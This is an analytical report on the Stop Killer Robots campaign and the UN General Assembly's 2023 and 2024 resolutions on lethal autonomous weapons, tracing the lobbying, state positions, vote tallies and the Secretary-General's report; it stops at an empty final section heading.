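# Stop Killer Robots and UN General Assembly Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons

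## What the campaign wants and why it turned to the General Assembly

On 22 December 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to gather governments' views on these weapons and report back the following year. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty and had lobbied for the resolution, although it did not open treaty talks. The coalition turned to the Assembly largely because states could vote there in New York, whereas for almost a decade they had discussed the weapons in a Geneva forum where a single government can stop any decision.

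### The weapons and the treaty

An autonomous weapons system selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor processing rather than human input at that moment. *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), Stop Killer Robots' question-and-answer paper for governments, explains that the person who activates the weapon does not determine specifically where, when or against what it applies force. Artificial intelligence is not part of the definition, and some weapons with autonomous functions are decades old. The campaign accepts that armed forces have generally kept these older weapons under control by limiting the types of target, the area and the length of time. It is concerned about newer systems, in which AI makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict and understand.

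The campaign holds that the use of force must remain under "meaningful human control". It chose "control" because the term is common in international law and is stronger and broader than "intervention" or "judgment", which a few states preferred, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020). "Meaningful" excludes control that is only superficial. An operator who approves every strike on a screen without time to look at it has some control, but presumably not enough to meet this standard.

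The coalition began in October 2012, when a small group of organisations met in New York and agreed to work for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). Human Rights Watch was a founder. The coalition had more than 250 member organisations in about 70 countries by the end of 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and over 270 by October 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

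The campaign's demand has become more detailed since 2012. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes a treaty that would prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It would also prohibit systems that target people, even under close human supervision. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules that keep them under meaningful human control. A ship's defence against incoming missiles, for example, would probably be regulated rather than banned. Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and regulation the two-tier approach. They also tend to say "legally binding instrument" where the campaign says "treaty", because the phrase covers a protocol to an existing treaty as well as a new treaty.

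### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

The obvious place for such a protocol was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, with much of the work taking place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) made up of government delegations. The group can recommend a course of action, and a meeting of all the parties then decides what the group may do next and for how long. Both bodies decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion of 2005 defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so a single state can block a protocol even if the other 127 want it.

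Human Rights Watch traced the practical effects of this over eight months. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, called for a legally binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference only told the experts to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions prevented its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and delegates spent the other three in informal sessions. In July they could not agree whether the group should meet for ten or twenty days in 2023.

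Human Rights Watch was arguing for a change of forum, so its choice of episodes is not neutral. But the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, also described more than eight years of inconclusive talks. Russia's tactics were only part of the problem. The United States led a group of six states that proposed principles and good practices, and the United Kingdom wanted a manual on how existing law applies. The consensus rule protects a minority from decisions it rejects, and governments that did not want a treaty were using it for that purpose, so more cooperative behavior in Geneva would not have produced a protocol.

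In the General Assembly, by contrast, all 193 UN member states may vote, as Human Rights Watch (2024) noted. A government tables a draft resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and others may co-sponsor it. If the committee votes in favor, the full General Assembly, or plenary, votes on whether to adopt the draft. A resolution like this one needs only a majority of those voting, so a government that objects can vote no and put its reasons on record, but it has no veto.

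The General Assembly also includes more states than the CCW, which dozens of UN members have never joined. Article 36 (2023), a British organisation within the campaign, pointed to Caribbean states as a group without representation in the CCW. In its lobbying brief *5 Reasons why a resolution at the UNGA is vital for progress* (2023), Stop Killer Robots complained that the Geneva talks had concentrated on the laws of war and the use of the weapons in armed conflict. It said the talks had largely passed over ethics, proliferation, international security and "digital dehumanisation", its term for treating people as data for machines to act on.

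The Assembly could not impose anything on states. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) pointed out in its coverage of the draft that only UN Security Council resolutions are binding. The Assembly can, however, give a negotiating mandate, which is a formal decision to start negotiating a treaty rather than keep discussing one. It did so in 2016, when 123 states voted to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference adopted its treaty the next year with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the vote against would have blocked it. But the nuclear-armed states stayed away, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

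That precedent is the best evidence both for and against the campaign's strategy. Defenders of the CCW say that all the major military powers take part in it, and that rules on high-tech weapons need the participation of the states that build them. Human Rights Watch replied that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even among states outside it, and cited cluster munitions, which it said many non-members were phasing out. This argument has some force, but it is less convincing for a technology when the states concerned are investing heavily in it and don't yet know its limits. Even if a vote in New York got the campaign past a Russian or American objection, it could not make either country join the treaty.

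### The road to draft L.56

A year before the vote, on 13 October 2022, Stop Killer Robots (2022) told the First Committee in New York that the experts' latest report from Geneva had been "stripped of its substantive content". The campaign, then a coalition of 190 organisations, warned governments against becoming complicit in the deadlock and urged them to launch negotiations.

Eight days later Austria delivered the first joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly, on behalf of 70 states. The signatories included the United States and the United Kingdom, which had opposed a binding protocol the previous December. They could sign because the text contained no call for one. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022) says that Austria drafted the statement for broad appeal and left open whether the outcome had to be a treaty and whether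 the CCW was the only way to reach it.

The 70 states' joint statement is milder than the campaign's summary of it. Both appear in Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022). According to the summary, the states emphasised the need for internationally agreed rules, including a combination of prohibitions and regulations. In the statement itself, they said that views were converging on that approach, and they supported agreed rules and limits "where appropriate and necessary". They used "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" instead of "meaningful human control", and acknowledged that states understood such terms differently. They also asked the Secretary-General to press for an outcome in the GGE, which suggests they were not calling for the talks to leave Geneva.

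Even so, Article 36 saw the elements of a larger plan. States would use the 2023 talks in Geneva to refine the content of a treaty, and build confidence at meetings elsewhere. They would then choose, before the end of 2023, between a free-standing negotiation and one with a UN mandate. The meetings took place, but states did not make that choice in 2023.

The preamble to Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023), acknowledged four of these gatherings. The Netherlands, with South Korea, held a summit on military AI in February 2023, and Luxembourg hosted a conference in April. The two regional conferences mattered more to the campaign. UNA-UK (2023), the British association of UN supporters, reported that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called on 24 February for "the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument. The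 Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* rated their communiqué significantly stronger than rival statements from the same weeks, including an American proposal for a political declaration on responsible use. Stop Killer Robots had held an international meeting of civil society groups just before the Costa Rica conference.

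The campaign helped organise the Caribbean conference in Trinidad and Tobago on 5 and 6 September. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM, 2023) named it as a partner of the regional security agency that hosted the event, and Orr (2023), speaking there for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), thanked it as one of the convenors. The conference's declaration came close to the treaty the campaign wants, with bans on uncontrollable systems and on systems that apply force against people, and rules for the rest. Caribbean states also encouraged work on the subject in the General Assembly. In *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (Stop Killer Robots, 2023), the campaign then asked states to promote, co-sponsor and vote for the coming resolution.

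UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported a treaty, and in July 2023 he called for one by 2026. He repeated the call on 5 October with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the scale of force, and where, when and for how long they may operate, with a human able to supervise them and switch them off. The same day, Stop Killer Robots (2023) told governments that voting for the resolution would be a step towards what Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the two were still appealing for negotiations to begin in August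 2026.

The resolution was a much smaller step than the appeal. Before the vote, the campaign conceded in its question-and-answer paper that the draft did not explicitly call for negotiations, but argued that it would build confidence towards them. Limited support for new law may help to explain why the draft went no further. The campaign's papers that autumn put the number of states in favour at between "over 90" and 100, about half the UN's membership and well short of the 123 that had voted for the nuclear conference. Wording that left the treaty question open, as in the joint statement of 2022, could attract many more states.

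Austria presented the plan to other governments in Geneva on 20 September, with ten co-sponsors already signed on. The campaign responded with its two briefing papers for governments and a slogan, #VoteAgainstTheMachine, launched in Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023). On 11 October the First Committee set aside at least an hour and a half for civil-society speakers, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 9th meeting* (2023). In its statement to the committee that month, the campaign said ten years of discussion had brought no concrete outcome and offered to support any state willing to launch negotiations. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots noted in the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's *First Committee Monitor* (2023) that Haiti, Equatorial Guinea,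 Kiribati and Vanuatu, all outside the CCW, spoke about the weapons that week, some for the first time.

It is harder to establish how much of this influenced governments. States wrote the draft, which the First Committee numbered L.56. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) itself credits a cross-regional group of governments with developing the wording through consultations in Geneva and New York. The most suggestive evidence of the campaign's influence comes from the Caribbean. No Caribbean Community state was among the ten co-sponsors in September. Trinidad and Tobago was among the 27 sponsors later listed in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), and Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados and Belize had also joined by the committee's vote on 1 November. The timing is consistent with the request the campaign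 made after the September conference, but equally consistent with persuasion by Austria or by Trinidad and Tobago's diplomats.

The lobbying in Britain is better documented, and its results were mixed. UNA-UK's *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action* reports that the association and its partners in the campaign urged the government to sign the joint statement of 2022, and it did. In October 2023 they wrote to the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, asking him to co-sponsor the resolution and vote for it. According to UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*, the Foreign Office replied that it was "considering the resolution seriously" and had discussed the text with the co-sponsors. It also maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The UK campaign called the refusal to state a position "grossly inadequate". The United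 Kingdom was not among the draft's 43 sponsors when the First Committee voted.

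## What Resolution 78/241 says, how states voted and how the campaign responded

### The text

Resolution 78/241 is two pages long, with nine preambular paragraphs and four operative ones. In the first operative paragraph, the UN General Assembly stressed "the urgent need for the international community to address the challenges and concerns" that autonomous weapons systems raise. It wanted states to do this "in particular through" the GGE in Geneva, and to keep improving their understanding of the issues. The Assembly was therefore referring states back to the forum that the campaign had come to New York to get around.

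In the second paragraph, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on the weapons, including on what part people should play in the use of force, and to report on those views in detail at its next session. The third paragraph extended the request to international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, whose views would go into an annex. The fourth put an item called "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda for 2024. Austria had tabled its 2023 draft under a catch-all item, "General and complete disarmament". The separate item meant that the subject would come back the following year whether or not the talks in Geneva had made progress.

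The resolution does not call for negotiations, a prohibition or a moratorium on developing or using the weapons. It recognises the Secretary-General's efforts on the issue in his New Agenda for Peace but omits his 2026 deadline. It does not define the weapons or use the phrase "meaningful human control".

The campaign got more of what it wanted in the preamble. The Assembly affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems. It expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups. These were among the subjects the campaign said the Geneva talks had neglected. But supporters of military AI could quote the preamble's statement that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", although it refers to emerging technologies in general,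 not autonomous weapons in particular. The Assembly also underlined the "significant progress" of the GGE, whose report the campaign had dismissed a year earlier as emptied of substance.

At least some of this deference to Geneva was added while governments were discussing the draft. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly First Committee (2023), Türkiye's delegate said he appreciated the amendments made "to emphasize the role of the CCW". Türkiye still abstained, while other governments cared about the same wording and voted yes. Poland's delegate called it crucial to keep language tying the subject to the GGE, and said the draft did this satisfactorily.

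### The votes

A delegation that dislikes part of a draft can ask for a separate vote on it. When the First Committee took up L.56 on 1 November 2023, delegates voted separately on 11 of its 13 paragraphs before voting on the whole draft. No delegation requested a separate vote on the other two paragraphs, one on the promise of new technology and one praising the GGE.

The table shows the votes in favour, votes against and abstentions for eight of the results. The figures come from the UN General Assembly First Committee's *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023).

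| Text put to the vote | Committee, 1 November | Plenary, 22 December | Against in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble: international law applies | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 | India |
| Preamble: arms race, conflict threshold, proliferation | 149–1–13 | 137–1–14 | India |
| Preamble: Human Rights Council resolution | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 | Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Paragraph 1: urgent need to act, in particular through the GGE | 154–0–12 | 140–0–13 | None |
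| Paragraph 2: report on states' views | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 | None |
| Paragraph 3: views of civil society and others | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Paragraph 4: agenda item for 2024 | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Whole text | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |

Five states voted against the paragraph on human rights, more than opposed any other, although it only noted that the UN Human Rights Council had adopted a resolution on new military technologies by consensus in 2022. Russia, Belarus and Mali objected to hearing from civil society and to returning to the subject in 2024. China supported only one of the 11 paragraphs, which describes the "serious challenges and concerns" that military uses of AI and autonomy raise.

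South Africa voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the request for a report. Its delegate said that CCW members had already made their views clear and that the report would cost a substantial amount. The first point is true, but the request also went to the dozens of states outside the convention.

The eight states that abstained on draft L.56 as a whole were China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the five permanent members of the Security Council, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted in favour. The British government had declined to tell campaigners how it would vote, but voted yes at both stages.

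The plenary dealt with most of the committee's texts on 4 December. It postponed six, including the one on autonomous weapons, so that the Assembly's budget committee could review their costs, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts as Geopolitical Realities Test Sustainability*. On 22 December, the plenary again voted separately on the same 11 paragraphs and then adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2023). Another 26 states did not vote.

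Yes votes on the whole text fell from 164 in committee in November to 152 in the UN General Assembly plenary in December, mostly because fewer states voted (167, down from 177). According to the two roll calls, 13 states that had voted yes in committee did not vote in plenary, and two more, Madagascar and South Sudan, abstained. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in committee, voted yes in plenary. Niger went from voting against to abstaining, which reduced the votes against from five to four.

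The 13 absentees included the Bahamas, Belize and Sierra Leone, which had all co-sponsored the draft and are unlikely to have turned against it in seven weeks. Timor-Leste, also among the 13, told UN officials afterwards that it had meant to vote for the first paragraph. The votes on the other postponed texts also suggest that absences, not changes of position, reduced the yes vote. Five of the six went to a vote on 22 December, and each got between eight and twelve fewer yes votes than in committee. Yes votes for a resolution on verifying nuclear disarmament, which no state opposed at either stage, fell from 175 to 167, but those for the resolution on the landmine treaty, which the plenary voted on earlier, on 4 December, rose from 161 to 170.

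The two states that switched to abstaining, South Sudan and Madagascar, are harder to explain. South Sudan abstained on a range of disarmament texts that December and was the only state to abstain on one about new weapons of mass destruction, so its vote may have had little to do with autonomous weapons. Madagascar's reasons are unclear.

### Would the Assembly undermine Geneva?

Russia's delegate, Mr Belousov, spoke first on 1 November and told the committee the draft was "aimed at undermining" the GGE. He called the group the "only and best forum" for the subject because the states developing the weapons took part and decisions required consensus. He argued that moving the discussion to the United Nations would split it. India, which also voted no, argued that parallel mandates would duplicate effort and resources, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution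 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons, as Speaker Warns* (2023). China, Israel and Türkiye gave similar reasons for abstaining.

Several governments that voted yes shared this worry. The United States said the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the GGE's work, but that it did "not support the creation of a parallel process". It also thought the time was not right to start negotiating a treaty, and said states should first clarify how existing law applies. It recommended the draft articles it had submitted in Geneva with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Australia took almost the same position. South Korea added that "an arbitrary deadline would not be helpful", presumably referring to 2026.

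Other supporters had different hopes for the resolution. Indonesia and Argentina valued it because it would bring in states that do not usually take part in the CCW's discussions. Brazil, which had chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, thought the group might benefit from fresh views. Pakistan wanted a new CCW protocol and thought other UN bodies could play a complementary role. Egypt's delegate said progress in Geneva was minimal because some states believed they could keep "an absolute dominance" in the technology and so resisted any fair set of rules. He wanted the work done under the United Nations and suggested its Disarmament Commission as one place to continue it.

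The Russian charge that L.56 created a rival negotiation is weak, because a report and an agenda item are not a negotiation and the first operative paragraph names the GGE as the main channel. Belousov had a stronger case about where some supporters hoped the resolution would lead. Egypt said it wanted a larger UN role, and the campaign had come to the General Assembly to escape the consensus rule. American support depended on the resolution not starting negotiations there, whereas the campaign supported it in the hope that it would.

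On 17 November, between the committee and plenary votes, the CCW's parties, meeting in Geneva, gave the GGE up to 20 days of talks across 2024 and 2025. This was the first test of whether the committee vote had damaged the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch, the group was to work by consensus and draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

This went somewhat further than the "possible measures" of the 2021 instructions, because the group would now draft the elements of a document. But the phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether that document would be a binding protocol or a political declaration, and Human Rights Watch pointed out that the CCW's parties had still not agreed to negotiate and adopt a protocol. Russia had feared that the vote in New York would stop the Geneva talks, but it had not. The vote may have encouraged governments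 to agree on a more ambitious mandate. However, the United States and Australia had both told the First Committee that they wanted a strong mandate for the GGE, and they may have wanted one regardless of the vote.

### Existing law, benefits and definitions

Russia also disagreed with the sponsors about the weapons themselves. Belousov said that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need updating. He opposed a treaty and a moratorium, though the draft contained neither. He complained that the draft dwelt on risks and ignored benefits, arguing that these weapons could perform some tasks more efficiently than human operators and with less chance of error. He said presentations to the GGE had shown the weapons' usefulness in defence, in fighting terrorism and in dealing with mines.

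He was partly right about the balance. The preamble mentions benefits, but only those of new technology in general, and it says much more about dangers. His argument from accuracy is less convincing as a case against new rules. A weapon may well make fewer mistakes than a person at a narrow task such as intercepting missiles, and the two-tier approach would allow many such weapons. But accuracy at narrow tasks does not show that existing law is enough for weapons whose effects the user cannot predict.

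Egypt answered the legal argument with an ethical one. Its delegate said that even if an algorithm could work out what is lawful, "it can never determine what is ethical", so it must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people. Türkiye accepted the campaign's standard of meaningful human control, but its delegate said existing law was sufficient because using lethal autonomous weapons without such control would conflict with humanitarian law. The campaign wants new law because no treaty yet sets out what human control requires.

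Iran's first reason for abstaining was that the draft did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons. It also thought that human rights had no place in a disarmament resolution, and objected to the preamble's praise for conferences, at least one of which it said had deliberately excluded some states. China complained that the sponsors had confused two concepts by using "autonomous weapons systems" in some places and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in others. The draft does use the terms inconsistently, which could matter because without the word "lethal" the term might also cover weapons meant to injure people or destroy equipment.

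None of this was much of an obstacle to asking governments for their views, since each could explain what it understood by the term. A treaty, however, would need a definition, or at least a clear scope. Türkiye warned that a binding text without a definition would be open to abuse, and that the underlying technologies, such as sensors and computer vision, also have civilian uses. The disagreement is about whether states must agree on definitions before they negotiate. China said that it would support negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states had agreed on definitions. But negotiators can settle definitions while writing a treaty, and if a body that works by consensus has to agree on them first, any government that doesn't want a treaty can hold up negotiations by continuing to disagree.

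### How the campaign responded

Stop Killer Robots published its response to the committee vote under the headline "164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly". The campaign called the resolution "a step forward" that pointed the way to legal rules keeping force under meaningful human control. It acknowledged that the resolution did "not go far enough to call for negotiations", but said that the text built confidence between states and signalled a need for urgent political action. It also said the resolution gave the international discussions a "much needed infusion of energy and purpose".

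The campaign singled out the fourth operative paragraph as critical because the agenda item would give states "a further platform within UN fora" to pursue action. It did not mention that the Assembly had named the GGE as the main place to address the issue, and it ended its quotation about the "urgent need" to act just before the words "in particular through", which introduce the GGE. This was selective, though unsurprising in a press statement, and the campaign accurately described what the Secretary-General's report would contain.

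Stop Killer Robots promoted the vote beforehand as a "historic opportunity". In its response, it called the resolution the "first ever" on the subject but did not describe it as historic or a landmark. Some of its members were more enthusiastic. Marius Pletsch, who worked on the campaign for a German peace organisation, called the vote "an important and historic milestone" towards a binding instrument. He also saw a practical benefit in the roll call, because it gave campaigners their first broad picture of how states would vote. The Italian Peace and Disarmament Network, another member, called the resolution "a major step forward" that paved the way for negotiations, as the website Atlas of Wars reported. In the same statement, the network acknowledged that the resolution stopped short of calling for negotiations.

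The campaign's weakest claim was that the result demonstrated a "widespread desire from states to make progress towards new international law". Many of the 164 states that voted yes did want that. But the United States and Australia had voted yes while telling the committee that it was too early to negotiate a treaty, and Poland and Japan had said that the subject belonged in the CCW. The vote showed very broad agreement that autonomous weapons deserved attention and that the Secretary-General should ask governments about them.

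Human Rights Watch drew a similar conclusion from the final vote, and on 3 January 2024 it urged the countries that had approved the resolution to promote negotiations on a treaty to ban and regulate the weapons. Mary Wareham, its arms advocacy director, said the wide support showed that governments were "prepared to take action" and that they should move towards a treaty "without delay". She said the resolution stressed how urgently states needed to tackle the dangers of "removing human control from the use of force". The Assembly used milder wording, referring to "challenges and concerns" and asking only for views on the role of humans.

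Human Rights Watch also noted that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, which had all opposed the resolution or abstained, were investing heavily in military AI and related technologies to develop autonomous weapons. It said more than 100 countries considered a new treaty necessary, urgent and achievable. Since 152 states had voted for the resolution, this suggests that dozens of them supported it without being ready to support a treaty.

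## From the Secretary-General's report to the first New York talks

### The replies and the report

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office asked governments and others for the views that Resolution 78/241 had requested. It received 91 replies. States, groups of states and regional organisations sent 58, and the ICRC and civil society groups sent the other 33, according to Human Rights Watch. Guterres released his report, a 179-page UN General Assembly document, on 6 August. It begins with a short summary of what states wrote, followed by his conclusions, but most of it reproduces the replies.

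The summary attributes opinions to "several" or "many" states, or notes only that "the view was expressed", without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell how many governments wanted a treaty. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by the campaign's own research project, Automated Decision Research, found clear support for negotiating a treaty in 35 of the 58 official submissions. Some form of prohibition or regulation had support in 47, and 36 backed a standard of human control. Only 12 referred to a ban on systems that target people, one of the campaign's two main demands.

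These totals mix individual governments with groups, and some countries count more than once. Costa Rica, for example, sent its own reply and also joined submissions by Ibero-American states and by the sponsors of a draft CCW protocol. Automated Decision Research also summarised the replies of 49 individual states, which show governments' positions more clearly. Thirty supported a treaty and eight did not: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 11 had taken no position or left the form of an agreement open.

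Of the eight that objected, Australia and the United States still thought it was too early, as they had told the First Committee in 2023, while Russia saw no convincing reason for immediate restrictions. China, one of the 11, proposed banning "unacceptable" systems and agreeing a legal instrument on "acceptable" ones, but wanted states to do this in the CCW, by consensus.

The replies were less encouraging for the campaign about where to negotiate. Twenty-seven submissions described the CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum, including some from supporters of a treaty. Bulgaria, Chile, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the Philippines wanted a new protocol to the convention. Costa Rica called for an open negotiating mandate within the United Nations, and Malawi thought the General Assembly should consider starting negotiations in 2024, but few others went that far. The UN's summary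 covers the idea of negotiations in the Assembly in one sentence.

Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. He called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed". He urged the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's work as soon as possible and other states to join the convention. He encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the subject but did not ask it to open negotiations. He suggested that states could hold informal consultations on his report.

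### What the campaign wanted from the report

Stop Killer Robots had asked for considerably more. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) called for a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly "as soon as possible" and repeated the case for a forum without a veto or consensus rule. The campaign thought the years in Geneva had been useful because they had given states a broad understanding of the weapons and of the two-tier approach, which negotiators could use as a starting point.

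The submission also set out what meaningful human control would require. The person using a weapon must be able to anticipate the effects of an attack well enough to judge it morally and legally, and must be able to explain those effects afterwards. The user therefore needs to understand how the system works and the setting in which it will operate. The system must be predictable and reliable, and the user must be able to limit where and for how long it functions. The campaign would ban any system that cannot meet these conditions. It also wanted to ban systems that target people, even if they met these conditions, and warned that with such systems, biased technology could end up making life-and-death decisions.

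When the report came out, the campaign used it to press for action at the Assembly's autumn session. Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out in UN Secretary-General* (2024) called the warning that "time is running out" the report's key takeaway and said the report reflected that existing international law was insufficient. Guterres and many of the states that replied held that view, but his officials also recorded that several states considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Human Rights Watch told governments to move their discussions out of the CCW and quoted Guterres's description of the Assembly as "a venue for inclusive discussions", but left out his appeal to the CCW's parties to finish their work.

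Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, written for the Arms Control Association, gave more weight to the disagreements, observing that Guterres had emphasised common ground while states remained divided over both the treaty and the forum. They reported that delegates at the GGE's session of 26 to 30 August argued over how to define the weapons and how much human oversight to require. India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed language they considered too restrictive, and the group agreed on very little. In response, many delegations supported considering a treaty in the General Assembly. Brazil's delegation said the consensus procedure "should not be an excuse" for delay.

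### Resolution 79/62

In October 2024 Stop Killer Robots told the First Committee that more than 120 states had called for treaty negotiations. It had put the number in favour of a treaty at more than 115 in its submission earlier that year. The new figure was close to the 123 votes that had launched the nuclear weapons ban talks in 2016, so the campaign appeared to have nearly enough support to try the same thing. But some of the treaty's supporters, including Germany, wanted to negotiate it in the CCW, so the campaign could not count on their votes for a rival process in New York.

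Austria's new draft, L.77, proposed two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025, much as Guterres had suggested, rather than negotiations. The campaign still described it to the committee as "a positive step forward" and revived the previous year's slogan, asking all states to "Vote Against The Machine" by supporting the draft. Campaigners also gathered in Tokyo for a #VoteAgainstTheMachine action, according to SGI (2024), a Buddhist organisation that had helped the campaign organise the Caribbean conference.

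The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The plenary adopted it as Resolution 79/62 on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and nine states not voting, according to the UN General Assembly.

The campaign gained a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in which every state could take part, including those outside the CCW. The ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry could also attend. The consultations would cover all of Guterres's report, including proposals that the GGE had not discussed in detail. The sponsors also had the Assembly note his repeated calls for a treaty, which it had not done in 2023. To reassure states that preferred Geneva, they specified that the consultations would be held "in full complementarity with" the GGE and support its mandate.

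Stop Killer Robots was harsher after the committee vote than in its October statement. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), it called the resolution "a small step forward" but "extremely disappointing" because it did not reflect that most states wanted to launch negotiations urgently. It also said states had failed to respond to the use of military AI in Gaza. In its earlier submission, the campaign had acknowledged that the Israeli tools supported human decisions and were not autonomous weapons systems, so Gaza was evidence of a wider danger more than an example of the weapons the treaty would cover.

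The campaign blamed a small number of "highly-militarised states", which it said had demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. It did not name them, but Human Rights Watch (2024) said that the resolution contained no negotiating mandate because a few states, "notably the United States", had vigorously opposed one. The campaign concluded that states needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". But the changes were made in the General Assembly, which is already such a forum. The sponsors presumably accepted them because they wanted broad support, including from states with large armed forces, and they would face the same choice over any future negotiating mandate.

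### Which states moved

The committee votes suggest that support did not grow between 2023 and 2024. The same number of states, 177, voted in committee each year, but yes votes fell from 164 to 161 and abstentions rose from eight to 13. In the plenary, yes votes rose from 152 to 166. Human Rights Watch called the 166 votes a record and said they showed "wide and growing" support, but 17 more states voted than in December 2023, when absences had held the total down.

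The paragraph on the consultations also received fewer votes than the whole text. The committee voted on it separately, with 131 in favour, 4 against and 20 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The whole text received 161 votes in favour. Much of the difference came from states that did not take part in the separate vote, but seven more states abstained on the paragraph than on the whole text.

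Russia and Belarus voted no again. North Korea, which had abstained in 2023, joined them, while India went from voting no to abstaining. *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024), from India's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, said that the GGE was already dealing with the full range of concerns and repeated the country's objection to parallel processes. India had voted no on the same grounds in 2023, so these objections do not explain the change. The promise that the consultations would support the GGE may have helped persuade it to abstain. India still voted against two paragraphs of the preamble, one because it thought human rights law and international criminal law were outside the committee's remit.

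Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in the plenary. None of them had opposed or abstained on the 2023 resolution, and Poland had voted for it in committee after securing what it considered satisfactory language on the GGE. Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes names none of the six, although some may have joined a statement the United States made on behalf of a group.

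For five of the six, the most likely reason is the choice of forum. In May 2025, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states signed a joint statement that opposed any process outside the GGE. Ukraine, the sixth, did not sign it. It was relying heavily on drones in its war with Russia and may not have wanted to encourage new limits on autonomy, but that is an inference.

Fiji's abstention is odder, because it had co-sponsored the 2023 resolution and its submission to Guterres recommended starting treaty negotiations immediately. Several other co-sponsors had also dropped off the list by the committee vote, when L.77 had 27 sponsors, down from 43 for the previous year's draft. Those missing included Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg, all of which later signed the joint statement in favour of the GGE.

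Russia had not softened its position. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the sponsors were using inclusivity as a pretext to launch a parallel discussion in New York. The delegation saw no "added value" in the consultations, because states outside the CCW could already attend the GGE. However, those states attended as observers and had no part in the GGE's decisions. Russia also thought the draft gave unwarranted emphasis to the subjects the campaign most wanted to raise, such as ethics and human rights.

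### Two days in New York

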